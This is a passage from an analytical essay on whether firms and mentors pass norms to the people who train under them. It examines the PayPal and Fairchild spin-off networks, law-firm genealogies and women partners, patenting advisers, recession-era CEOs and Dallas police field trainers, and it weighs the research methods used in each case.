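Many start-ups have hired friends and worked them hard without producing anything like PayPal's network. Hobart (2019), in *Where Do Business Mafias Come From?*, tries to explain this by comparing PayPal with Tiger Management, a hedge fund that closed in 2000. Tiger's former employees founded funds that together manage far more money than Tiger did at its peak. Hobart finds four things that the two firms had in common:

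- They recruited talented people from an unusually narrow pool.
- They had only about 200 staff, who worked very long hours, so nearly everyone was at most one introduction away from everyone else.
- They ended in a way that left most staff with enough money to start a company but not enough to retire.
- Their founders or richest employees stayed active and funded the others.

Hobart's third point depends on PayPal having sold too early. He calculated in 2019 that 98% of its value came after the sale. The company has since declined, and Roytburg (2026), in *The 'PayPal Mafia' built a $1.5 billion fintech pioneer*, values it at about $40 billion, but eBay still paid less than 4% of that. Hobart suggests that if Facebook had accepted Yahoo's $1 billion offer in 2006, its early employees might have formed a similar network.

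Timing also made former colleagues more important to one another. Rabois recalls that in 2003 almost no investors outside the group except Sequoia would fund consumer internet companies. Founders with rich friends from PayPal could start one when others couldn't.

The theory is plausible, but Hobart fitted it to two firms he already knew had produced famous networks. He would also need to look for firms that had all four features but produced no such network, and he accepts that such a small sample cannot separate skill from luck. Baxter was far larger than PayPal and stayed in business while its managers left, which suggests that at least two of the features are unnecessary. Most of Hobart's explanation concerns selection, contacts, money and timing. Shared norms may have helped, but a network like PayPal's could probably have formed without anyone carrying those norms into a new company.

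A more basic objection is that people remember PayPal because its former staff succeeded. Helft's article appeared just after Google agreed to buy YouTube, and the nickname spread a year later. Helft does mention a failure, Epoch Innovations, which sold a product for people with dyslexia. Rabois worked there and Thiel invested millions. There were probably other failures that nobody thought worth connecting to PayPal.

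Forrest counts seven companies worth over $1 billion from about 220 people and calculates that PayPal's rate was 350 times Google's. This comparison is too generous to PayPal, because the figure for Google rests on Thiel's guess that its former staff had created between one and three such companies, and two of PayPal's seven are Musk's. Former colleagues also helped one another with money and advice, so the seven successes were not independent. Seven would still be remarkable if someone had picked PayPal in advance, but it was picked afterwards, and among thousands of start-ups one was bound to have the best record.

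Soni's answer to whether PayPal attracted remarkable people or made them remarkable is "a bit of both". The history of its early staff cannot show how much each mattered, because the founders chose people for traits that might have led them to start companies anyway. Forrest's 220 also exclude about 700 PayPal customer service workers in Omaha, Nebraska. They worked there through the same crises, but they had different jobs and were not recruited through the founders' university friends. A study of their later careers would help show whether working at PayPal was enough to make someone more likely to start a company.

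## Family trees of firms, from Fairchild to Silicon Valley law firms

PayPal became a popular example only after its former staff had succeeded, so its history is little help in estimating how often such firms produce nothing. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by tracing the founders of every firm in an industry, including the firms that failed. They can then draw an organizational genealogy, a family tree that links each parent firm, where a founder used to work, to the progeny firm that the founder started. The most famous one covers Silicon Valley's chip makers, and nearly all of its lines lead back to Fairchild Semiconductor.

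### What a line on the tree means

Hoefler's *Semiconductor family tree* (1968), one of the first such trees, appeared in the trade paper Electronic News. A trade association later turned it into a poster. The poster's first version, Hoefler, Smallwood and Vincler's *Fairchild / Silicon Valley genealogy chart* (1977), traced 66 companies to Fairchild. The Semiconductor Equipment and Materials Institute's *Silicon Valley Genealogy* (1986) shows 129 companies as microchips wired together, with the founders and their previous employers named below each one. According to the Computer History Museum, a 1986 printing included 126 companies that trace "directly" to Fairchild.

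"Directly" is misleading, because most of the 126 firms were more distant descendants of Fairchild. The economist Steven Klepper used the same chart in *Silicon Valley* (2007) and counted only 24 direct descendants.

Even deciding which firm descends from which takes judgment. Klepper treated the previous employer of the first founder listed as the parent, so the other founders' employers are usually left out. The museum calls Rheem Semiconductor, which started in 1959, the first Fairchild spin-off, but its founders came from both Hughes and Fairchild. National Semiconductor was founded in Connecticut in 1959 and was struggling by 1967, when it hired Fairchild's head of manufacturing, Charles Sporck, to rebuild it in California. Klepper follows the usual practice and counts it as a descendant of Fairchild. Wilfred Corrigan, who founded LSI Logic, started at Transitron and rose through Motorola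 before he ran Fairchild. If people are most impressionable in their first job, Transitron may have influenced him most, but the tree links his company to Fairchild.

In *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances*, the sociologist Damon Phillips (2002) used explicit rules to build a family tree of Silicon Valley law firms. He went through annual directories of lawyers from 1946 to 1996 and found 513 firms with at least two attorneys. He counted a firm as progeny if any founder had worked at another Silicon Valley law firm in the previous three years. This gave him 137 progeny, 19 of which had more than one parent. Founders from San Francisco firms did not count, so some firms with no recorded parent did have one elsewhere. Still, the rules gave him a large group of firms with no recorded parent to compare with the progeny, while the 1986 poster has hardly any because almost every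 company on it descends from Fairchild.

A line on a family tree of firms shows that someone who worked at one firm gained authority at another, which is only one of the four links needed for a norm to pass between them. The line does not show how long the founder stayed at the parent firm, what job he did there or what he thought of the firm.

### Fairchild's culture and its descendants

William Shockley, who had helped invent the transistor, set up a laboratory in Mountain View, California, in 1956. He was a brilliant scientist and an excellent judge of talent, but a very poor manager. He also gave up on silicon transistors in favor of a device of his own that proved hard to manufacture. In 1957 eight of his leading employees left and founded Fairchild with money from an East Coast company, Fairchild Camera and Instrument. Fairchild made the silicon transistors that Shockley had abandoned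 and later developed the integrated circuit.

According to the Computer History Museum, Fairchild's managers valued openness over hierarchy, and Intel built on their approach. Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore, two of Fairchild's eight founders, started Intel in 1968, so the resemblance may show only that the same people ran both companies the same way, as with Levchin at PayPal and Slide.

The museum traces this norm to Hewlett-Packard, an older electronics company nearby whose bosses practiced "management by walking around". Fairchild's eight founders came from Shockley's laboratory, which is therefore its parent on the family tree, but they had fled that firm's management and do not seem to have picked up the norm there.

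Accounts of Fairchild's stock options also seem to conflict. The museum credits Fairchild's early use of them with encouraging people to take risks. But Klepper reports that Fairchild gave its leading managers very few, and that this was a major reason Sporck left for National. Perhaps Fairchild granted options early but sparingly. If so, former managers who were more generous at their own companies may have been correcting Fairchild's practice rather than continuing it.

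In *The semiconductor community in the Silicon Valley*, Assimakopoulos, Everton and Tsutsui make the stronger claim that Fairchild started an informal, democratic culture, which successive generations of its descendants spread until the mid-1980s. They used computerized network analysis of the poster to identify the most central companies, including Fairchild, Intel and Hewlett-Packard. However, the poster lists only names, dates and previous employers, and has no measure of culture, such as how many layers of management a company had. The analysis can identify routes by which a culture could have spread, but not whether it did, because a rigidly hierarchical company with the same founders would look identical on the chart. A better test would compare working practices at Fairchild's descendants with those at Texas Instruments and Motorola, two big chip makers that did not descend from Fairchild.

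A norm can spread through a family tree even if most firms drop it. Suppose every firm has *k* progeny, and each progeny of a firm with the norm keeps it with probability *f*, independently. A firm with the norm then has an average of *kf* progeny that keep it. After *g* generations, the expected number of firms with the norm is *kf* to the power *g*, which grows if *kf* is greater than 1. But the norm survives along any single line of descent with probability *f* to the power *g*.

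If each firm has three progeny and *f* is one half, the fifth generation contains 243 firms, and on average 7.6 of them have the norm. Someone looking for examples of the founding firm's influence could find several, even though a firm picked at random from that generation has only a 3% chance of having the norm. There is also about a 24% chance that the norm eventually dies out, because the first few firms to have it may have no progeny that keep it.

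Real trees are much less even. Of the 101 chip makers Klepper studied, 74 had no recorded progeny. Fairchild had 24, so a norm there had 24 chances to pass directly to another firm, while an equally good norm at most other companies had none. The example also leaves out copying between unrelated firms, which is apparently how Fairchild got its openness.

### Why better firms had more and better progeny

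Klepper compared the chip industry with the early car industry, where Olds Motor Works played a role like Fairchild's. Olds made the first car to sell in large numbers, and seven of the industry's firms were its progeny. Klepper counted a chip firm as leading if it was ever among the top 20 producers, and he used a similar standard for cars. In both industries, leading firms had progeny more often than other firms did, and their progeny were more likely to become leading firms.

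| | Chip makers, to 1986 | Car makers, 1899–1924 |
|---|---|---|
| Progeny per 100 years of production: leading parents | 10.5 | 9.4 |
| Progeny per 100 years of production: other parents | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Leading parents' progeny that became leading firms | 19 of 73 (26%) | 11 of 56 (20%) |
| Other parents' progeny that became leading firms | 2 of 18 (11%) | 4 of 86 (5%) |

The leading firms were also much bigger and had fewer progeny for their size than the others. The difference in success among the chip makers' progeny could be due to chance, since the smaller group had only 18 firms. But the two exceptions in that group both had founders who had worked at a top-20 producer earlier in their careers, which supports Klepper's view that experience at a leading firm was close to essential.

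In *The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters* (2009), Klepper describes this pattern as organizational reproduction and heredity. In his earlier paper, he gives two possible reasons for it. Better firms may have had better employees to begin with, or they may have taught their employees how to organize a company and compete. The first explanation is selection and the second is mostly the teaching of skills, so the pattern could arise even if parent firms passed no norms to their progeny.

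A founder's former employer could also influence a start-up through its reputation. In *Coming from good stock*, Burton, Sørensen and Beckman (2002) studied Silicon Valley start-ups whose founders came from what they call entrepreneurially prominent firms. These start-ups were more likely to pursue an innovative strategy, and the innovators among them were more likely to get outside financing. The researchers attribute this to people at such firms hearing about opportunities sooner and to investors seeing them as less risky.

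According to AcaWiki's summary, *Coming from good stock* measured a firm's prominence by how many start-ups in the sample had come from it. This suggests that family trees could be partly self-reinforcing, because if investors favor founders from firms that have already produced many founders, those firms will produce more. Some of the investors were also former colleagues. Don Valentine, who had worked at Fairchild, started Sequoia in 1972, and Eugene Kleiner, one of Fairchild's eight founders, co-founded the investment firm Kleiner Perkins the same year.

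The comparison with Detroit also gives reason to doubt that an open culture explains Silicon Valley's growth. Detroit had no equivalent of Stanford, and its car makers became famous for a style of mass production that people usually see as the opposite of Silicon Valley's. Yet its leading firms, like Fairchild, produced more and better spinoffs than other firms did. The success of Fairchild's descendants is therefore weak evidence that they inherited its way of working.

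### Founders who left after a disagreement

Many of these founders left because they disagreed with the people in charge. *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2009) offers a theory of such departures. People with similar views start a firm together, then receive different information about what it should do next. Their views tend to converge as they share this information, but managers sometimes give an idea too little weight because they find it hard to judge. If outsiders can judge the idea better, and it seems valuable enough to justify the cost of starting a firm, its supporters leave.

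Olds Motor Works lost several of its best people this way. Ransom Olds had given up control to Samuel Smith, a wealthy businessman with little experience of manufacturing. Olds clashed with Smith and his son over whether to make bigger cars and how to reduce defects, and in 1904 they forced him out. He then founded Reo. At Olds Motor Works, sales head Roy Chapin and chief engineer Howard Coffin proposed a new four-cylinder car. The Smiths withdrew their support at the last minute, so in 1906 Chapin and Coffin left to make it at a new company, E.R. Thomas-Detroit. When the new head of that company would not make Coffin's next car, they helped found Hudson.

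Fairchild's founders had similar quarrels with their own employees and colleagues. Moore ran research at Fairchild. The company led the industry in work on a new type of chip but could not turn it into products because it kept research and manufacturing apart. His frustration with this was one reason for founding Intel. The founders of AMD left Fairchild after a new chief executive arrived from Motorola and brought in his own managers.

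One would expect spin-offs like these to differ from their parent firms on the point that caused the quarrel. An employer can evidently influence founders by showing them what to avoid, but that does not pass on a norm. Researchers would miss this influence if they looked only for similarities, and would mistake it for inheritance if they counted every link in the family tree. Most of the quarrels were about which car or chip to make, though, and someone can reject a firm's product plans while keeping its assumptions about how to run a factory.

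Thompson and Chen, in *Disagreements, Employee spinoffs and the Choice of Technology*, point out that many spinoffs were also founded to continue old ideas that the parent was abandoning. William Durant, for example, had started developing small, cheap cars at Buick, which became the center of General Motors. The bankers who ousted him dropped the project, and he took it up again at Chevrolet. On this point Chevrolet was closer to the old Buick than General Motors was, so comparing the two companies just after the split would have wrongly suggested that Durant had rejected his old firm's approach.

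Fairchild's progeny lost people in turn. The head of National's analog division left to found Linear Technology because he thought National saw analog chips only as a way into a better business. Cypress began because AMD was not interested in a low-power technology that later became very important. Klepper finds that leading chip makers in Silicon Valley had progeny about twice as often as those elsewhere, even without counting Fairchild. A norm of willingness to leave that spread from Fairchild might explain this difference, but it could also be due to chance. Klepper suggests other causes too, including the supply of venture capital and the example of earlier founders who had done well.

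### Women partners in Silicon Valley law firms

The closest test of whether a norm passes from parent to progeny concerns the promotion of women. In *Organizational Genealogies and the Persistence of Gender Inequality*, Phillips (2005) used his law firm data to test whether founders from firms with women in leadership were more likely to promote women. He followed 421 firms founded after 1962, of which 134 were progeny, until each had its first woman partner or until 1996. Only 18 of the 134 progeny had one by 1996.

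Phillips measured the share of the parent firm's history, up to the founder's departure, in which it had at least one woman partner, and did the same for women associates, the salaried lawyers below the partners. He also counted how many years the founder had worked there at the same time as women of each rank. If a firm had a woman partner from its fifth year to its tenth, and a lawyer joined in year 15 and left in year 20 to start his own firm, the parent would score 0.25 for women partners, but the founder would have spent no years there at the same time as one.

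The parent's history with women strongly predicted how soon the progeny appointed a first woman partner. In the main model, the coefficient for women partners was 8.90, so if the parent had women partners for an extra tenth of its history, the progeny appointed its first at about 2.4 times the rate. The coefficient for women associates was −7.41, so an extra tenth of the parent's history with women associates roughly halved the rate, given the same history of women partners. Women had the worst prospects where the parent had long employed women as associates but never promoted one to partner.

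The negative result is especially interesting because founders had little reason to seek out and copy a firm with such a record. It also shows that employing women was not enough, since women did better at the progeny of firms that had never employed women lawyers than at those of firms that had long kept them as associates.

The exact numbers deserve little confidence because the model estimates about thirty coefficients from 18 promotions. Taken literally, it implies that the progeny of a firm that always had women partners would promote a woman at more than 7,000 times the rate of the progeny of a firm that never did. The direction of the effect is more believable, partly because it also appears when Phillips compares the progeny with all the firms that had no local parent. As a group, the progeny were no different from those firms. But progeny promoted women faster if their parents had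 a history of women partners, at about the same rate if their parents had no women, and more slowly if their parents had long employed women only in junior posts.

Phillips also checked for selection, since a lawyer who favored promoting women might have chosen a firm with women partners and later started a similar one. He controlled for the shares of women among the parent firm's partners and associates when the founder joined. Lawyers who had joined firms with more women partners were more likely to promote women later, but the parent firm's history still mattered. This check is better than anything available for Baxter or PayPal, though the share of women in one year is a crude guide to why someone chose a job. The control may also remove some of the influence Phillips wanted to measure. If newcomers are especially impressionable, the partners they met in their first year may have shaped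 their views, and Phillips would be counting that influence as selection.

Continuing ties between the old and new firms could also explain their similarities. Some former associates got business from their old firm through referrals, which could give the two firms similar clients and similar reasons to organize work the same way. Phillips controlled for the type of law each firm practiced but not for referrals.

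Founders who had been associates resembled their parent firms more than founders who had been partners did. Phillips estimates that when the parent had women partners for half of its history, the effect was 2.84 times as strong for former associates, and the equivalent figure for women associates was 3.31. This is consistent with early jobs leaving the strongest imprint. But Phillips also notes that associates had usually seen only one firm from the inside, and that copying an established firm made a new one look respectable.

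Partners had seen more alternatives and often left because they disagreed with how the firm worked. Craig Johnson, a key partner at Wilson Sonsini, the leading law firm in Silicon Valley, founded the Venture Law Group partly to change how lawyers divided up work, became partners and shared profits. But clients noticed no difference in how the new firm dealt with them, so Johnson had evidently kept some of his old firm's practices.

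It is less clear whether the new firms inherited a norm. Founders who had worked alongside women partners for longer were no more likely to promote women, once Phillips took the parent firm's history into account. About a quarter of the sample had never overlapped with a woman partner, although their old firm had once had one. This suggests that founders copied procedures, such as mentoring programs or targets for billable hours, rather than simply learning from female colleagues that women could lead. A founder might copy a generous maternity leave policy, believing it progressive, without noticing that the old firm never promoted the women who used it. Inequality would then persist even if nobody at the new firm believed in it.

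However, Phillips did not observe these procedures, and his evidence for them is indirect. A parent's history of women partners mattered less when the new firm had a very different ratio of associates to partners, and so presumably organized its work differently. The same test for women associates was inconclusive. Working with women partners did seem to matter among the 100 firms with only male founders, so changed beliefs may have played some part, though Phillips is cautious about this result because the models were less stable.

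Phillips's 2002 study provides further evidence that lawyers took more than clients and contacts with them. It found that new firms whose founders came from more than one parent firm were more likely to fail. If only contacts mattered, founders from two firms should have had an advantage. Phillips argues that they brought incompatible ways of working and had to negotiate between them.

*Falling Not Far from the Tree* (Feldman, Ozcan and Reichstein, 2019) compared organizational practices more directly, using a survey and official registers. In about 70% of comparisons between a start-up and an established organization other than its parent, the two were less similar than the average start-up and its parent. One would expect a figure closer to half if founders took no practices with them. The family resemblance was therefore noticeable, but in the other 30% of comparisons the start-up and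 the non-parent organization were at least as similar as that average.

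## Scientists, lawyers and managers followed through their careers

Family trees of firms record which employer a founder left, but little else about the founder. Researchers who follow individuals can find out when someone started work, under whom and in what conditions, and compare this with what that person did ten or twenty years later. They can also include people who never founded a firm. One of the most carefully designed of these studies is about biologists who took up patenting.

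### Young scientists whose advisers patented

Life scientists who want an academic career usually spend several years after their doctorate as postdoctoral researchers in an established scientist's laboratory. Azoulay, Liu and Stuart (2017), in *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching*, tracked the training and later activities of academic biomedical scientists and found that young scientists tended to take up patenting if their postdoctoral advisers patented.

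Patenting reflects a scientist's norms more closely than most things researchers can count. Many academic scientists think discoveries should be free for anyone to use, so a professor who files a patent is at least implicitly taking a position on what academic science is for. Azoulay and colleagues treat patenting as a sign of a scientist's orientation toward commercial science.

Selection could produce the same pattern, since a commercially minded graduate might look for a commercially minded adviser. The researchers' answer has four steps:

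1. A young scientist chooses an adviser mainly for the research topic and the location of the laboratory.
2. The adviser also has habits and opinions that the young scientist did not consider when choosing, including whether to patent.
3. Among young scientists who wanted the same topic and place, it is therefore largely a matter of chance who gets an adviser who patents.
4. If those who got one go on to patent more than the others, the adviser probably influenced them.

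Azoulay and colleagues call this "partially deliberate" matching, because people choose the relationship but not everything that comes with it. They supported the first step with 62 oral histories, in which scientists described their career choices, and with a statistical model of which scientists paired with which advisers. The oral histories are weaker evidence because, unlike the model, they depend on scientists' memory and candor. A scientist who joined a laboratory partly for its links to industry might prefer to say in a recorded interview that the science attracted her.

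Topic and place still cause a problem, because advisers in some fields patent much more than advisers in others. Suppose that 100 scientists train in an applied field, where 80 of them have advisers who patent, and 100 train in a basic field, where only 20 do. Suppose also that 40% of the applied scientists and 10% of the basic ones later patent, whether or not their advisers did. Then 34% of the scientists with patenting advisers will patent, against 16% of the rest, so the advisers will seem to have more than doubled the rate even though they had no effect.

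The researchers dealt with this partly by weighting. They estimated the probability *p* that a scientist with given characteristics would have an adviser who patents. In the standard version of this method, each scientist who had such an adviser gets a weight of 1/*p*, and each of the others gets 1/(1 − *p*). In the example, the few basic scientists with patenting advisers then count five times each and the 80 applied ones count 1.25 times each, so both fields carry equal weight. The rate becomes 25% in both groups, and the false effect disappears. In the real data, the adviser still had an effect after weighting.

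Weighting can only correct for characteristics that the researchers measured, so they also used an instrumental variable. This is a factor that changes a scientist's chance of having a patenting adviser but has no other connection with whether the scientist later patents. Suppose the factor raised the chance of having a patenting adviser by 20 percentage points and the chance of later patenting by 4 points. Because it could only have affected patenting through the adviser, having a patenting adviser must have raised the chance of patenting by 4/20, or 20 percentage points, for the people whose adviser it changed. The researchers also found an effect of having a patenting adviser with this method.

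The reasoning could still fail. Advisers also choose their students, and one who patents may prefer applicants with an interest in business, even if the applicants never thought about patenting. An instrument can also affect patenting directly. One based on location, for example, would fail in cities where investors and biotechnology companies encourage everyone to patent.

The research topic is harder to rule out as an explanation, because young scientists often continue their adviser's line of work. Laboratories in the same field can differ in how marketable their discoveries are, and a young scientist who leaves with a marketable project may patent it without any change in her views. Studying trainees who left before their adviser began patenting would help to separate the two explanations. If they patented as much as trainees whose advisers were already patenting, the topic would be the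 likelier reason.

Even if the adviser did influence the young scientist, the adviser may have passed on skills and contacts rather than a norm. Someone who has watched an adviser file patents knows how to do it and has probably met the university's patent lawyers. But most research universities have an office that helps with the procedure, so lack of skill probably does not stop most professors from patenting. This study is therefore probably the best evidence so far that someone in authority can pass on a norm that the newcomer did not choose. It does not show that an organization can do so, because the influence came from one adviser, and neighboring laboratories at the same university could have taught the opposite.

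### Early mentors in Nashville

A senior colleague can also pass on contacts. In *Not All Bridging Ties Are Equal*, McEvily, Jaffee and Tortoriello (2012) studied bridging ties and the growth of law firms in Nashville, Tennessee, between 1933 and 1978. Bridging ties connect people who would otherwise have no link to each other. They let a person hear things that close colleagues do not, but earlier research had found that they tend to decay quickly. The researchers argue that ties to mentors from early in a lawyer's career are an exception, and can help a firm grow long afterwards.

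This fits the idea of a sensitive period, because the timing of a lawyer's tie to a mentor mattered as well as whether he had one. But promising young lawyers probably found well-connected mentors more easily, and they might have built successful firms anyway. Growth is also a poor measure of how a firm treated its clients or junior staff, since two lawyers could learn opposite views of the profession from their mentors and both end up with large firms.

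### Chief executives who started work in a recession

Unlike their mentors, whom they partly choose, people have no control over the state of the economy when they are 24. Schoar and Zuo (2011), in *Shaped by Booms and Busts*, used this fact to study 2,058 chief executives who ran large listed American companies between 1992 and 2010. They reconstructed each executive's complete career and checked whether the country was in recession in the year he or she turned 24, the most common age for starting a first job. The 21% who turned 24 in a recession year were classed as "recession CEOs". Schoar and Zuo used age instead of actual starting dates because a well-informed graduate might wait for a recession to pass.

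Recession CEOs reached the top job about a year and a half sooner than others born in the same decade, and had held fewer positions before that. But the companies they ran had about 20% lower sales. These CEOs were also 4.3 percentage points more likely to have started at a private company, and 3.1 points less likely to have started at one of the ten firms best known for producing chief executives. When the researchers took the size and ownership of the first employer into account, almost half of the difference in company size disappeared.

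The researchers then looked at how these people managed, using a larger group of 4,152 chief executives. They compared different leaders of the same company, so that a cautious company would not make its leader look cautious. Under a recession CEO, a company spent less on buildings and equipment and less on research, each by about 0.4% of its assets a year. It had slightly less debt, and its sales grew 1.6 percentage points more slowly. It also paid more of its profits in tax, apparently because it did less to avoid tax. Return on assets was about the same.

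These differences are small, but they appear some twenty years after the person's first job. They are also unlikely to be due to chance. When Schoar and Zuo assigned the label "recession CEO" at random 1,000 times, only seven trials produced a result for capital spending as strong as the real one. However, recession CEOs also kept less cash than others, which is surprising for cautious managers. The researchers suggest that this may be a side effect of these CEOs' approach to tax, since companies often kept cash abroad to avoid paying tax on it at home.

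Some of the pattern may arise because boards that want to cut costs choose chief executives known for cutting them. The figures therefore do not show what would happen if companies were randomly assigned chief executives who had started their careers in a recession. Schoar and Zuo found no significant change in companies' policies in the year before the new leader arrived. They infer that even a board that had already decided on a change needed the right person to carry it out.

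It is less clear that these people learned caution from an employer. Schoar and Zuo attribute the effects of recessions largely to the first job, and their results on careers support this. But they did not control for the first employer in their analysis of management style, so they cannot separate the influence of a small or private company from that of the recession.

There is some evidence that recessions affect people directly. Columbia Business School's *How Macroeconomic Conditions Shape Future Career Choices* (2024) describes an analysis of nearly 20,000 American workers surveyed between 1973 and 2014. Those who had experienced a recession between the ages of 18 and 25 tended to put income ahead of meaningful work for the rest of their lives. Those who had experienced a boom at that age tended to put meaningful work first, and economic conditions later in life mattered much less, if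 at all. Unlike most research on career imprints, this analysis concerns what people value. But the values came from the state of the economy, and some workers may have acquired them before they had an employer.

### Joining a firm in good times or bad

An employer's fortunes can also differ from the economy's. Tilcsik (2014), in *Imprint-environment Fit and Performance*, followed professionals at two information technology services firms and interviewed some of the people involved. He examined whether the firm was prosperous or struggling when each person joined, and how well that person performed in later years. People performed best when later conditions resembled those they had joined in.

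Whether an imprint helps or hurts therefore depends on later conditions. Someone who joins when money is short may learn to do a lot with very little, but be slow to take advantage of a large budget. Someone who joins in a boom may learn the reverse. In an article for the Rotman School of Management, Tilcsik points out that this puts people who join at either extreme at a disadvantage. If the firm usually returns to normal, they will spend most of their time there in conditions that do not suit them, and will benefit only if the extreme comes back.

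Selection explains this pattern less easily than it would explain a simple difference between people hired in good and bad years. Firms can probably be choosier when they hire few people, but then the people hired in lean years should do better whatever happens next. Tilcsik's theory predicts instead that the same group will do well in some years and badly in others. Selection could produce this only if lean years attracted people who were already suited to lean conditions. That is possible, but applicants would have to know a good deal about the firm's finances and about themselves.

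However, chief executives do not seem to follow the same rule. Schoar and Zuo tested whether recession CEOs do better than others when a recession comes, as they should if people perform best in familiar conditions, and found no difference. Both results may be true, because a company's profits depend on much more than its chief executive, while a professional's performance reflects mostly his own work. Or perhaps people learn something useful about a struggling employer by working there, while a recession only makes them more careful with money.

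A newcomer's first position in the firm's network of working relationships may matter too. Tilcsik (2012) applies the same idea to this position in his dissertation, *Remembrance of Things Past*. He argues that it helps or hinders people later depending on how well what they learned from it fits their current situation.

Managers can also influence what newcomers learn by choosing their first projects. Between 2020 and 2022, a private Chinese company that develops products for the space industry randomly assigned more than 500 new employees to projects during their first two years. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Employees Assigned More Complex Projects Early In Their Work History Had Better Career Outcomes*, those given more complex projects earned more professional certificates, reported learning more and appeared more often in the company newsletter. These outcomes were associated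 with more promotions, higher rewards and better supervisor evaluations.

Random assignment rules out the possibility that the most able recruits picked the hardest projects, so this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the studies of executives and lawyers. The study also shows that first assignments can change both what people know and how well known they are. But employees with earlier experience in a similar industry gained the most, so the effect does not seem to depend on being new to working life. The researchers followed people for a short time inside one company and did not measure their views on how work should be done.

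### The cost of old habits

The best evidence that old habits can harm work at a new employer comes from Dokko and colleagues' study of an insurer's call centers. They had usable records for 771 applicants, 197 of whom the insurer hired, and coded more than 7,200 earlier jobs by industry and occupation. The insurer rated employees' skill and performance separately, for different purposes and with different raters.

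Experienced recruits performed about as well as inexperienced ones because the benefit and the harm of experience were almost the same size. By the study's estimates, a worker with five years in the same occupation gained about 0.08 points on the six-point performance scale from having more skill than a worker with one year, but at equal skill he performed about 0.10 points worse. Both effects are small, since typical workers differed from the average by about 0.7 points.

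The managers judged experienced recruits more harshly. One senior human resources manager said that the company had paid extra for people from its competitors, and that they were the least successful of all. Experience had no significant effect on performance overall, so the figures do not support this as a general claim. But if experienced recruits were no better and cost more, the insurer was probably wasting the extra money. Managers may also have noticed these recruits' mistakes more, since an adjuster who confidently does the wrong thing is more memorable than a beginner who asks for help.

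Dokko and colleagues tested other explanations for the negative effect of experience. People with long work histories might have changed jobs often because they were difficult to work with, or supervisors might have expected more of them and rated them lower. Controlling for the number of earlier jobs and for high pay made little difference. Experience in other occupations, which averaged about eight years, had no significant effect on performance. The problem therefore arose when the old job was similar enough to the new one for old habits to seem appropriate, and not simply because older or more settled workers found it hard to change.

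The drawback of prior experience also seems to have lasted. The researchers expected it to shrink as people got used to the insurer, but found no sign that it did, although the average employee had been there for four years. Experienced recruits' advantage in skill faded over the same period, so they may become less valuable to the insurer the longer they stay. But a study of only 197 employees could easily have missed a slow improvement.

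A survey of 104 employees comes closest to testing whether norms caused the drop in performance. It asked them to rate how well they fitted the insurer's culture on a scale from 1 to 5. Among those who rated their fit at 2, employees with five years of prior experience performed about 0.2 points worse than equally skilled employees with one year. Among those who rated it at 4, the extra experience did not lower performance. One would expect this if experience did harm only when the old employer's norms conflicted with the new one's. But poor performance may also lower employees' sense of fit, since someone who has just had a poor review is likely to feel that he does not belong.

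Another weakness of the study is that it counts months in an occupation, not at a particular company, so the habits could be common to claims adjusters everywhere. To identify one employer's imprint, researchers would have to compare adjusters from different insurers.

The correction for the insurer's choice of whom to hire uses the local unemployment rate at the time of each application. It therefore also depends on the researchers' assumption that this rate affected who got a job but not how well that person later performed. That assumption is somewhat doubtful if Tilcsik is right that conditions on joining have a lasting effect on performance, though he studied the fortunes of the firm, not those of the surrounding area.

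### Skills, caution, contacts and norms

The evidence from individual careers is strongest for skills. The Chinese company's random assignments show that early work can build them, and the insurer's records show that people can take them to another employer. The chief executives' lower spending and borrowing seem to reflect an attitude to risk more than a skill, because they did not help in recessions. The Nashville study is mainly about ties. Tilcsik's findings are harder to classify, because a person's performance could depend on habits, expectations or technical skills that suit particular conditions.

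Only two of the studies, by Azoulay and colleagues and Dokko and colleagues, provide much evidence about norms at work, and both do so indirectly. Neither measured people's beliefs about the right way to work both before they joined an employer and after they left. Company archives rarely record such beliefs but usually record pay, promotions and performance ratings, so researchers have learned much more about how a first job affects someone's career than about how it affects their opinions.

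## Doctors, police officers and soldiers whose first posts were partly assigned

Young biologists choose their advisers, even if not for their views on patenting. In some other occupations, where people start depends much more on an employer, a test or a lottery. Selection is then a less likely explanation for their later behavior, because they have less freedom to pick a first post that suits their existing habits.

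How close the assignment is to random depends on the setting. Students in one entrepreneurship class got their mentors at random. Police commanders in Dallas pair recruits with trainers without considering the recruits' records, which is nearly as good as random assignment. The US Army uses test scores to decide which occupations are open to a recruit, so the assignment is close to random only for people who scored near a cutoff. New American doctors have the most choice, because they and the hospitals rank one another before a central system matches them for a residency, the several years of specialist training after medical school.

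### Police recruits and their first trainers

After the police academy, a Dallas recruit spends six months on patrol with field training officers, experienced officers who supervise and grade newcomers. Adger, Ross and Sloan (2023), in *The Effect of Field Training Officers on Police Use of Force*, tested whether recruits pick up their trainers' readiness to use force. Commanders send recruits to one of seven divisions according to staffing needs, then pair each recruit with a trainer there. Commanders said that recruits' characteristics and academy results play no part in these assignments. In the records, recruits with forceful trainers were much like the others in age, race, sex and education, which supports the commanders' account.

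The researchers used 3.9 million emergency calls from 2013 to 2019 to measure how often each trainer had used force before the recruit arrived, adjusting for the neighborhood, the time and the type of call. They then examined the calls the recruit answered after training. Force included takedowns, pepper spray, Tasers and pointing a gun at someone, but not handcuffing a person who cooperated.

In the published version of the study, a trainer whose use of force was one standard deviation above the average raised a recruit's use of force by 14% to 18%. Northeastern University's *Police recruits learn a lot from their field training officers* reports these figures but calls such a trainer "slightly" more forceful, which is misleading because in the 2023 draft such a trainer had used force at about 2.4 times the average rate. Force was rare, occurring on a little over one call in a thousand,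 so the increase amounts to roughly one more incident in every 5,000 or 6,000 calls.

This is probably the best evidence in any of these settings that newcomers absorb a norm of conduct. Recruits with forceful trainers used more force in cases without an arrest, and made more arrests for minor offenses that prosecutors then dropped. They did not make significantly more arrests overall, as they would have if they had simply learned to police more actively. In the draft, the effect was no smaller among the three-quarters of recruits who were never present when an officer used force during training, so a frightening early incident does not explain it. Leaving out calls that recruits later attended with their old trainers also made little difference.

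Adger and colleagues conclude that trainers teach recruits when force is appropriate. Recruits may instead learn to see the public as more dangerous, a belief about facts that could produce the same behavior. The study has no measure of recruits' opinions that could distinguish these explanations. It also counts a call as forceful if any officer there used force, so on some of these calls the recruit may not have used any.

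Recruits worked with three trainers in turn, but Adger and colleagues found that only the first mattered, with estimated effects close to zero for the other two. This is what one would expect if the first weeks on patrol are a sensitive period. However, the first trainer also took the recruit back for the last three weeks and did the final evaluation, so recruits spent more time with this trainer and had more reason to please them.

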